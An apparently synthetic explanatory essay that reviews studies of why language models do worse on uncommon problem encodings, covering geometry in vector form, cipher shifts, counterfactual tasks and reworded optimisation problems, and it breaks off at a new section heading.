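# Does training data explain why language models do worse on uncommon problem encodings?

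## Problem encodings and the geometry experiment that raised the question

A problem encoding is the form in which someone writes a problem, such as ordinary prose, coordinates, vectors, program code or a table. Changing the encoding changes the wording but not the question or the answer. People who have studied school mathematics can move between these forms and expect the same result each time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve a problem in one encoding but fail it in another. The usual measure of this inconsistency is the accuracy gap, the difference in percentage points between a model's accuracy on two encodings of the same set of problems.

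Language models may do worse on uncommon encodings because those encodings appear far less often in their training text. That may well be right, but rare encodings also tend to be awkward, and an awkward encoding would slow a solver down however common it was.

The area of a right triangle whose legs, the two sides that meet at the right angle, measure 5 and 12 is half of 5 times 12, or 30. A problem can ask for this same area in different forms. It can give the two lengths in prose. Geometers call this the Euclidean form, which uses lengths, angles and the relations between them, but no axes. In coordinates, the triangle might have its corners at A = (1, 2), B = (6, 2) and C = (1, 14), and the solver first has to calculate the lengths of the sides. In vectors, the problem might give AB = 5**i** + 0**j** and AC = 0**i** + 12**j**, the arrows from corner A to the other two corners. The textbook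 method is to take half the length of their cross product, a vector whose length equals the area of the parallelogram they span.

A language model receives each version of the triangle as a string of tokens, which are the words, word fragments, digits and symbols that software cuts text into. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The three versions are different strings with little in common beyond a few digits. Nothing in how the model is built guarantees that it will give the same answer to all three, so it has to learn to do so, and it may not.

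Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. Post-training follows and uses much less text, which developers choose for a purpose. It includes worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's correct attempts. Many developers now also use midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this as any phase between the other two, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training, with a larger share of specialised material such as code and mathematics.

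*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text anyone can download and search. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining another 100 billion. Post-training used about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), or roughly 1/130 as many as pretraining. But the developers focused the later stages on mathematics, code and reasoning. Anyone estimating how much vector geometry such a model was trained on therefore has to specify the stage, because an encoding that is rare in pretraining could still be common in the later stages.

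### The GeoRepEval experiment

In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (April 2026), Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues ran the triangle comparison on 158 problems from three sets of Indian school textbooks. They prepared each problem, on lengths, areas and volumes, ratios, or angles, in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form. Google's Gemini Pro drafted the parallel versions. A panel of mathematical experts checked that the three versions of each problem had the same constraints and led to a single answer, and the researchers revised or removed problems with ambiguous wording. They gave the resulting test, GeoRepEval, to eleven models, from open models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

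Each model got each of the 474 prompts once, with no worked examples and with random variation in the output switched off. It had to reply in JSON, a strict data format made of labelled fields. One field held the reasoning and the other held only the final answer, as a string such as "3/2" or "2\*sqrt(5)", and no other fields were allowed. The models could therefore write out their working, but only inside a single field without real line breaks. A reply that broke the rules counted as wrong. A script compared the final answers with the key, but it did not reliably recognise equivalent forms (6/4 for 3/2, or an angle given as an arccosine), so human reviewers checked roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the 5,214 replies.

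Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers report a stricter score, Invariance@3, the share of problems that a model solves in all three forms. Write $c_i^{E}$ for 1 if the model solves problem $i$ in Euclidean form and 0 if it does not, and likewise $c_i^{C}$ for coordinates and $c_i^{V}$ for vectors. With $N$ problems,

$$\text{Invariance@3} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{E}\, c_i^{C}\, c_i^{V}.$$

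The product is 1 only when all three factors are 1, so a single failure removes the problem from the count. Invariance@3 therefore cannot exceed a model's accuracy on its worst encoding.

Here are the main results from Jawandhia and colleagues. The last column gives the p-value of a paired test between the Euclidean and vector versions.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Invariance@3 | Wrong in all three forms | p, Euclidean against vector |
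|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.401 | 53 of 157 | 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.392 | 53 of 158 | 0.0003 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.266 | 72 of 158 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.462 | 61 of 158 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.468 | 59 of 158 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.665 | 28 of 158 | 0.118 |
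| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.178 | 77 of 157 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.145 | 59 of 110 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.120 | 96 of 158 | 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 96 of 157 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.044 | 111 of 158 | 0.050 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the pattern most clearly. Its score dropped from Euclidean prose to coordinates and again from coordinates to vectors, by 14 points in total. Nine of the eleven models did best on the Euclidean versions. The exceptions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 20B, did best on coordinates, but only by one or two points, which means little on 158 problems.

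McNemar's paired test is the right one here because it compares a model's results on the same problem in both forms. It ignores problems that the model solved in both forms or in neither. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25 problems only in Euclidean form and 4 only in vector form. If the encoding made no difference, those 29 problems would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 4 would happen by chance about once in ten thousand tries. The split for GPT-OSS 20B was 11 to 4, which would happen by chance fairly often.

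Six of the eleven models show a statistically significant difference between the Euclidean and vector forms at p = 0.05, and LLaMA 3.1 8B is right at the threshold. Running eleven tests makes chance findings more likely, and dividing the threshold by eleven to correct for this leaves only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jawandhia and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals for Euclidean and vector accuracy do not overlap for four models, including GPT-OSS 20B. That is hard to reconcile with the sample size. With 158 problems, a 95 per cent interval around an accuracy of 0.77 extends between six and seven points either way, and GPT-OSS 20B's Euclidean and vector scores are only five points apart. The effect is therefore real in at least two models and likely in several more, but the test is too small to show much about the others individually.

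The small models don't fit the headline result about vectors very well. Qwen 2.5 7B fell 11 points from prose to coordinates, then scored slightly higher on vectors. LLaMA 3.1 8B lost seven points on coordinates and one more on vectors. Gemma 2 9B's score hardly changed, but it failed to give a valid reply to 48 of the 158 problems, which the researchers excluded. Where the weaker models' scores drop, most of the drop appears as soon as the problem is no longer in prose, and the choice of notation seems to matter little.

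A low Invariance@3 can also mislead, because the score is capped by the model's accuracy on each form. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.044, but it solved only 13 per cent of the vector versions, so it could not have scored higher than 0.13. A fairer comparison is how many of the problems a model solved in vector form it also solved in the other two forms. By the published counts, that was 63 of 73 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 of 21 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. The smaller model is still more erratic, but less dramatically than the raw scores suggest.

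### Doubts about the scores themselves

The column of problems that a model got wrong in all three encodings is the strangest part of the table. The problems are school exercises, yet GPT-5.2 failed 61 of them, well over a third, in every encoding, while GPT-OSS 20B, a far smaller open model from the same company, failed 28. Claude Haiku 4.5's score is also odd. It got only 60 per cent on this textbook geometry in its easiest form, but *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that it got 91.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of five hundred competition problems.

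Some of the problems may be faulty. Jawandhia and colleagues also publish Consistency@3, the share of problems on which a model gives the same answer to all three versions, right or wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 0.816 on this measure, against 0.462 on Invariance@3. The difference means that it gave the same wrong answer to all three versions of about 56 problems. A wrong entry in the answer key would produce this result. So would a real mistake by the model, but the model would have to reach the same wrong answer by three different routes on each of those problems.

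Faulty problems would lower overall accuracy without creating a gap between encodings. If anything, they would make a real gap look smaller. In the extreme case where all 53 problems that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in every form were faulty, its gap between Euclidean and vector versions on the remaining 104 would be 20 points instead of 14.

The instruction to answer in JSON may also have lowered scores. Lee and colleagues found that merely asking for a structured format reduced the accuracy of most of their open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) on reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B dropped about nine points on MATH-500 when asked for JSON. The effect also depends on how the format is requested. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on hard competition problems with free working, 51 per cent with the JSON mode built into OpenAI's interface, and 40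 per cent when the JSON instructions were in the prompt, as they were in GeoRepEval. Those instructions could well have lowered the small open models' scores. They don't explain the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy did not fall with JSON in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Some models can write long hidden reasoning before they reply, and developers can set how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that model does none by default, and the GeoRepEval paper does not report which settings it used. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-OSS 20B. This difference might fully explain why GPT-OSS 20B scored about twenty points higher than GPT-5.2, in which case the table compares settings as much as models.

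The main concern in comparing encodings is that scoring can create a large gap where none exists. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five models word problems that expressed the same quantity as a decimal or a fraction, in plain digits or scientific notation, and in metres or centimetres. GPT-OSS 20B at first scored 0.017 on the problems in scientific notation because the scoring program accepted "1.494e4" but rejected "1.494 x 10^4", a difference the prompt didn't mention. Once the program could read both formats, the score was 0.988. A reader who saw only the first score would have concluded that models can't do arithmetic in scientific notation.

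But some of the gaps in that study remained after the scoring was corrected. Mistral Small 4 solved 98 per cent of a set of problems in their original units and 70 per cent after a change to smaller units, and 265 of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. In one case, it gave the total length of eleven 330-centimetre boards as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3, which is wrong under any scoring method.

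GeoRepEval's hand review should have caught most harmless mismatches. The encoding can still affect the form of an answer, since a model may give an arccosine when a problem is posed with vectors and dot products but degrees when it is posed in prose. Any such answer that the reviewers missed would count only against the vector version. They would have to miss an implausible number to account for a split of 25 to 4.

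Gaps between encodings also appear outside geometry. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave five models 85 school algebra problems, each written as a story, as an equation, and as an equation spelled out in words. In one story, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the whole trip takes six hours. The equation version is "solve x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6." Every model's accuracy differed between versions, but the differences were modest and their size varied considerably across models. This study, too, counted replies in the wrong format as failures. Having the models write a short program instead of a bare answer did not reliably shrink the gaps, and for Llama 3.3 70B the gap grew.

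Two encodings of a problem can be mathematically equivalent and still leave the solver different amounts of work. Both versions of George's bus ride have the same answer, but the story version also requires the solver to find the equation, which is the hardest part. In the triangle problem, the prose version takes less work because it states the two numbers that matter, which the solver would otherwise have to derive from the coordinates.

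### Four explanations for the vector gap

Jawandhia and colleagues offer four conjectured explanations for the weak results on vectors. One is surface complexity. Vector problems are longer and contain more symbols, such as **i**, **j** and **k**, and long, symbol-heavy prompts may be harder for a model regardless of subject. The researchers tested this with a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from a prompt's length, symbol density and encoding. Encoding still made a significant difference for eight of the eleven models after they controlled for length and symbol density. This is evidence against surface complexity as the full explanation, although length and symbol density are crude measures of what makes a text hard to process.

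Another possible explanation is that vector solutions take more steps, so there are more places to go wrong. A closely related one is that algebra errors compound. The researchers read failed solutions and found that models frequently stated the correct vector formula, then got a sign wrong when expanding the components. On a triangle like the one above, where the Euclidean solution is half of 5 times 12, models often picked the wrong vectors or got the cross product wrong. This usefully describes how the models fail but doesn't fully explain why. Practice helps make long calculations reliable, so a model that had seen too little vector algebra would also be expected to make these mistakes.

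The remaining explanation is that the training data contains less vector geometry. Euclidean and coordinate geometry are standard in secondary schools everywhere, while vector geometry usually comes later and reaches fewer students, so textbooks and websites probably contain less of it. Jawandhia and colleagues rightly label this explanation speculative. It is inferred entirely from what schools teach, because the developers of the eleven models have not publicly documented their training text and outsiders cannot count what is in it.

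Their own table is also some evidence against the training-data explanation. If coordinate geometry is as familiar as they suppose, models should handle it nearly as well as the Euclidean form. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat do, but the performance of Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B drops as much on coordinates as on the supposedly unfamiliar vectors. These small models may have been trained on a different mix of text, but nobody can check this.

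### What "rare" might mean

The suspicion that an unusual encoding makes a question unfamiliar predates GeoRepEval. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) collected 709 mathematical prompts and labeled those that were probably not in the model's training text. They applied one label, "nontrivial problem encoding", to a hundred integrals from a public dataset that stores them in Polish notation, which puts each operator before the things it acts on, so x + 2 becomes + x 2. The researchers rewrote the integrals in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics, and reasoned that ChatGPT was very unlikely to have seen them in that form. ChatGPT did badly on them, with an average rating of 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5.

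The label is a little misleading, because LaTeX is about the most ordinary way to write an integral, and ChatGPT read it without difficulty. Each particular integral, as written in LaTeX, was rare. Frieder and colleagues also never posed the same integrals to ChatGPT in Polish notation, so their result is not evidence about a gap between encodings. As this example shows, "rare encoding" can easily refer to different claims about the training text, and at least four of these need separate names.

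Item frequency is how often the training text contains the exact question. Textbooks often use a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 because its third side is also a whole number, 13, so a model may have seen the prose version many times, along with the answer. Term frequency is how often the question's words and numbers occur, such as "triangle", "cross product", 5 and 12. Format frequency is how often the text uses the question's format, on any subject. Procedure frequency is how often the text contains worked examples of the method that solves the problem, such as half of base times height, or the cross product.

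These four can differ for the same problem. The integrals had a very low item frequency and a very high format frequency. Vectors in **i** and **j** are common in physics books, so their format frequency could be fairly high even if vector problems about the areas of triangles are scarce. The format also doesn't determine the procedure. A solver who gets the triangle in vectors may notice that the two arrows are at right angles, read off the lengths 5 and 12, and take half their product without using the cross product. Exposure is the general word for how much training text of some kind a model has seen, so a claim about exposure is vague unless it specifies which of the four is being counted and in which stage of training.

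The hypothesis is that models do worse on certain encodings because their training text contained less of them, in one or more of these four senses. One rival explanation is that these encodings are harder for any solver, whatever it has seen before, because they require extra steps or scatter the information. The other is that the model already has the skill but the wording fails to elicit it. GeoRepEval gives this some support, since several models scored far higher when told to rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it.

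## The view that models do better on what they have seen more often

Most of the evidence for the training-data explanation comes from tasks unrelated to geometry. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case in *Embers of Autoregression*. They start from the premise that a language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of internet text, and learns other tasks, such as decoding a message or sorting a list, as a by-product. They therefore expect a model to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, even when the tasks are equally complex.

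They leave post-training out of the analysis because it is much shorter than pretraining. Leaving it out was safer in 2023 than it is now for reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer.

### Why probability should matter when there is one right answer

A language model answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, splits the probability of an output given an input into two parts:

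$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well an answer fits the question. The prior, P(output), is how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the question. If a task has exactly one right answer, the likelihood should be zero for all the others, and the prior should make no difference. But a model learns from a limited number of examples, so its likelihoods are slightly wrong and several answers remain possible. The prior then helps decide between them.

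In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 journal version of the paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues give an example of GPT-4 decoding a message. The message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the coded letters favour "chanted" by nine to one, but that "changed" is a hundred times as probable as "chanted" in such a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of about eleven to one for "changed". The researchers don't claim that a model carries out this calculation internally, only that it should behave as if it did.

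They use this to derive three factors that should affect accuracy. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as text. Task probability is how likely a random sample of text is to illustrate the task, which matters because a model that has seen few examples of a task will have poor likelihoods for it. Input probability is how likely the text of the question is. They expect input probability to matter least, because neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones, whereas generalising to a new task is harder.

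Task probability is close to what the previous section called procedure frequency, and input probability combines item, term and format frequency. Output probability has no counterpart in that section. Two encodings of a problem have the same final answer, so the probability of that answer can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. The probability of the intermediate steps could still have an effect. A model that solves the triangle problem with vectors has to write out the components of a cross product, which is probably less common text than "half of 5 times 12".

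### Twenty-five ciphers

The best-known test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Each of the 25 possible shifts can be decoded by moving every letter back the same number of places. If any shifts are harder, they should be the larger ones, because they take more counting.

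People use some Caesar cipher shifts far more than others. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. To estimate the frequencies, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet". They removed false matches by hand, such as mentions of a gene called ROT2, and counted each remaining document once, under the shift it discussed. The three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13, with 13 well ahead of the rest and about 60 times as common as 2.

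These counts include any document that mentions a shift, whether or not it contains text encoded with that shift. The researchers first tried to count encoded words directly, but too many of the matches were not encoded text. For example, one shift turns "stop" into "rsno", which web pages use as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. C4 is also only a stand-in for the GPT models' training text, which is unpublished.

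The test used 100 sentences from a news site, each encoded with all 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and 51 per cent with a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3 per cent. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, decoded 21 per cent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

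The most informative score is GPT-4's 2 per cent for a shift of 2, because it is hard to see how that shift could be inherently much harder than shifts of both 1 and 3. Rot-13 does have a small built-in advantage. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same result, so a model can't go wrong by moving in the wrong direction. But shifts of 1 and 3 have no such advantage, and GPT-4 still did better on them than on a shift of 2.

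That ranking doesn't fit the frequency view very well, though. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two shifts it handled well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents than C4, since rot-13 appears mostly on forums while the other two appear in explanations of how ciphers work.

For the journal version, McCoy and colleagues also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Gemini 1.0 failed at every shift. The other models' accuracy all peaked at a shift of 13, but Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had presumably learned something closer to the general method. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its scores, but it still did better on common shifts. The same team later repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

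GPT-4's errors also fit the theory. When it couldn't decode a sentence, it often produced a famous quotation instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". A model with no usable likelihood can rely only on the prior, which is high for famous lines.

### Sorting words, sorting numbers and Pig Latin

Sorting words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order is another matched pair of tasks. The phrase "in alphabetical order" occurs more than 95,000 times in C4 and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, a ratio of about 150 to 1. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly from A to Z and 32 per cent from Z to A. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 76 and 15 per cent.

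McCoy and colleagues also had the models sort numbers, to test whether sorting backwards is simply harder. The two directions are about equally common for numbers ("in ascending order" occurs 21,562 times in C4 and "in descending order" 31,378 times). GPT-4 scored 82 per cent ascending and 80 per cent descending, so reversing the direction made little difference when both directions were familiar.

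People also find the alphabet harder from Z to A, but this is an effect of exposure, because they have practised it from A to Z. That is a reply to a sceptic who might call the control imperfect because people learn to recite the alphabet one way, while the digits of two numbers settle which is larger in either direction.

Pig Latin, a children's code, gives a finer comparison. It moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its versions differ only in how they treat words that start with a vowel. For example, "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another public collection of text, the researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these versions, respectively. GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin fell from 42 per cent to 23 per cent as the versions became rarer. Extra work can hardly explain this drop, because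 the versions differ by a single letter. But the counts are small, and neither GPT model showed a significant effect when translating back into English.

### From rare tasks to rare wordings

These tests vary the task, whereas a new encoding changes how the question is written but not the task. Input probability is therefore the closest of the three factors to a change of encoding, and it had the weakest effects. GPT-4 got 21 per cent of ordinary sentences right when writing them in rot-13, and 11 per cent of improbable sentences with shuffled words. Input probability had no significant effect on how well GPT-4 reversed lists of words, used Pig Latin or formed acronyms.

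GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the public figures whose names were most common in C4 and 23 per cent of those whose names were rarest. But a birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model must have learned it in training. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) had reported that models also did much better at arithmetic, where the answer can be calculated, when the numbers in the question were common in the training text.

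If this view is right, unusual wording should lower a model's accuracy only slightly when it leads to a method the model has seen often, and more when it leads to one the model has rarely seen. In the triangle problem, the difficulty would then come from the cross product, not the letters **i** and **j**. The algebra slips in GeoRepEval's failed vector solutions are at least consistent with this.

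McCoy and colleagues also ran one small test of encoding in the strict sense. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers and got 46 per cent right when the numbers were in digits, 39 per cent in lower-case words, 35 per cent in capitals and 17 per cent in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Only the drop for alternating capitals was statistically significant. The frequency view would predict this order, but the researchers did not count how often each format occurs. Alternating capitals probably also break familiar words into unusual tokens, which would make the problem harder for the model.

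Frequency explains another of their results less well. They asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, and accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That makes sense if the models had learned the calculation from temperature conversions. But accuracy also rose when the prompt opened with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information.

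### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took eleven tasks that models did well and changed one background assumption in each, calling the results counterfactual tasks. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where counting goes from 8 straight to 10. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that carrying starts at nine, so 27 plus 62 makes 100.

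A model might fail such a task because it ignored the changed rule. To check, the researchers asked simpler questions that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of those correctly. When told to think step by step, it got only 38.6 per cent of the base-9 sums right, against 98.2 per cent in base 10. In chess, with the knights and bishops swapped, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about where those pieces stood. But it judged whether an opening was legal with only 53.6 per cent accuracy, against 87.8 per cent on the normal board. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

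Results in other number bases suggest that frequency matters. GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent in base 8 and 74.0 in base 16, which programmers use, but 56.5 in base 11, which few people use. Base 11 is much closer to base 10 than base 16 is, so similarity to base 10 doesn't explain the difference. But the pattern is fragile, because on four-digit sums base 16 dropped to 9.1 per cent, below base 9 at 14.6. Wu and colleagues also judged which bases were common without counting how often they appear in a corpus. They concede that the bases may not be equally difficult, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer.

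Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on base-8 addition from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent, and adding sixteen raised its base-9 score to 88.4 per cent. GPT-4 probably already had most of the ability to add in base 8 but didn't fully use it when given only the question, since a single example is unlikely to have taught it.

All the models in this study date from early 2023 or before, so the scores are out of date. The design is also limited as evidence about encodings, because adding in base 9 instead of base 10 changes the right answer, which makes it a different problem rather than a different encoding of the same one.

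### The same problems in textbook and everyday words

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) came much closer to testing encodings. Its dataset, EHOP, uses three famous optimisation problems. The graph colouring problem is to colour each point in a network so that no two connected points match, using as few colours as possible. The knapsack problem is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All three are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

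The researchers generated 150 random instances of each problem, with up to nine points or cities or up to 24 items. They presented each instance in textbook wording and in three everyday "costumes". Graph colouring, for example, became the task of a teacher who has to keep friends in separate groups, or of a host who wants no two former partners at the same birthday party. The data and the answer stayed the same, so this is a change of encoding in the strict sense. Random instances are very unlikely to appear in training text, so a memorised answer can't explain a gap between versions.

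They also wrote inverted versions, which reverse the rule. In inverted graph colouring, two *unconnected* points can't share a colour. In inverted knapsack, the goal is to find the least valuable set that reaches a minimum weight, and in the inverted salesman problem, it is to find the longest trip. The researchers altered the data to match. For graph colouring, they connected every unconnected pair of points and disconnected every connected pair, so the correct colouring was the same as before and just as hard to find.

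The table shows the percentage of textbook instances that each model solved optimally in Duchnowski and colleagues' experiments, and the change in percentage points for the other versions. The everyday figure is an average over the three costumes, and the inverted figure is for textbook wording. The prompts for the first three models included an instruction to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with thinking on are reasoning models, which do this without an instruction.

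| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60.7 | −6.5 | −59.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7 | −17.8 | −38.7 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 34.7 | +16.4 | −21.4 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | −2.9 | −62.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 77.3 | +0.3 | −42.6 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0 | −1.8 | +2.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.3 | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 29.3 | −4.6 | −1.3 |
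| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 28.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 31.3 | −1.7 | −14.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.3 | −5.5 | −11.3 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 27.3 | −15.1 | −18.6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | −12.0 | −6.7 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 14.7 | −0.9 | +2.0 |

Putting the problems in everyday words had little effect on GPT-4o's scores. It lost 6.5 points on graph colouring and less than two on each of the other problems. With 150 instances, a 95 per cent interval around a score of 60.7 extends almost eight points either way. On a second set of instances, chosen because simple shortcuts fail on them, GPT-4o did slightly better with everyday wording on both graph colouring and knapsack.

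The results differed in another condition, where exact solving software did the optimising. The model only had to recognise the problem's structure and write it as code. GPT-4o solved 56.0 per cent of graph colouring problems in textbook wording and 43.8 points fewer in everyday wording. On the travelling salesman problem, its score fell by 37.1 points from 86.0 per cent. These drops are the study's best evidence that everyday wording is itself a handicap. However, Llama did 20.7 points better on graph colouring in everyday wording.

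Duchnowski and colleagues say that prompt length can't explain the differences. A careful reader may doubt this for the costumes, since by their own formula a network with 18 connections takes about 240 words in textbook form and 387 as a party problem. The claim does hold for the inverted textbook problems, which are almost exactly as long as the originals.

The two reasoning models do not consistently do worse when problems are put in everyday words, but R1's scores vary widely. It solved 62.7 per cent of knapsack problems in textbook form, 52.0 per cent in one everyday version and 80.7 per cent in another. Its 12-point loss on the travelling salesman problem came from unusable answers, since in those conditions it otherwise always found the best route. When the researchers read 100 of R1's failures across the dataset, 93 had run into the limit on output length. R1 may well have been able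 to solve more of these problems with a higher limit.

### Interference from the familiar question

The biggest drops in the table come from inverted graph colouring, and Duchnowski and colleagues take the results as evidence that models still depend heavily on what they saw in training. However, they did not check this by counting examples in a corpus. The inverted results may instead arise because models have seen the ordinary colouring problem so often that they apply its rule when they see "nodes", "connected" and "fewest colors". That would also be an effect of training data, but it would come from seeing a similar problem too often rather than seeing the inverted one too rarely.

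The two readings make different predictions about inverted problems told as everyday stories. If the difficulty comes from rare wording, telling the problem as a story shouldn't help, because the inverted stories are surely at least as rare. In one of them, the host wants to make things "as awkward as possible" and will only put two people at the same party if they used to date. If the familiar question interferes, the story should help, because it removes the words that trigger the ordinary rule.

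R1's results clearly support interference. R1 solved 38 per cent of inverted graph colouring problems in textbook words and between 77 and 87 per cent in the three costumes. Length limits don't explain the low score, since about half of its answers to the textbook version were complete colourings that broke the rule. Llama and Qwen3 with thinking on also did better in the costumes, but by ten points at most.

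Duchnowski and colleagues tested for interference by checking what share of GPT-4o's failed answers to inverted problems would have been right for the ordinary problem. The average was 10 per cent when the prompt included a worked example, and they concluded that the difficulty is more fundamental than misreading a word. But that average combines very different results for three problems, with 28.6 per cent for graph colouring and below 1 per cent for the other two. With step-by-step prompting and no example, the figure for graph colouring was 40.7 per cent.

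The 40.7 per cent figure probably underestimates the share of failures due to interference. GPT-4o solved only about 61 per cent of ordinary graph colouring problems, so even if it had always answered the ordinary question, only about 61 per cent of its answers would have matched. Interference could therefore explain roughly two thirds of these failures, assuming that few matches were accidental. For the travelling salesman problem, about 31 per cent of the failures would have matched if GPT-4o had always answered the ordinary question, but only 0.5 per cent did, so its 14-point drop needs some other explanation.

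Recognising the familiar problem doesn't close the gap between common and uncommon encodings. R1 named the underlying problem in 69 per cent of its attempts at inverted textbook versions, often adding that this was not the usual version. For the other models, the researchers added a sentence naming the familiar problem that the task resembled, and the gap remained in most conditions.

Interference of this kind can't explain the vector gap in GeoRepEval, because a vector problem follows the same rules as its Euclidean version. The problems reworded in everyday terms are the better comparison, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell very little when it solved those itself. The inverted knapsack results are also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models do worse on rarer problems. People seldom ask how to "fill a bag with worthless items", yet on the harder instances GPT-4o solved 36.7 per cent of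 those problems and only 18.0 per cent of the ordinary ones.

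## The view that uncommon encodings are harder in themselves

The main rival to the training-data explanation is that uncommon encodings are intrinsically harder, meaning that they would take any solver more work even if the solver had seen every encoding equally often. Multiplying 48 by 36 on paper is routine, but multiplying XLVIII by XXXVI is not, because Roman numerals have no columns of tens and units. Few people have practised with Roman numerals, but the lack of columns would make the multiplication harder even with practice.

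Besides requiring extra steps or scattering information, an encoding can be costly for a language model because it splits into awkward tokens.

### Counting the steps in a vector solution

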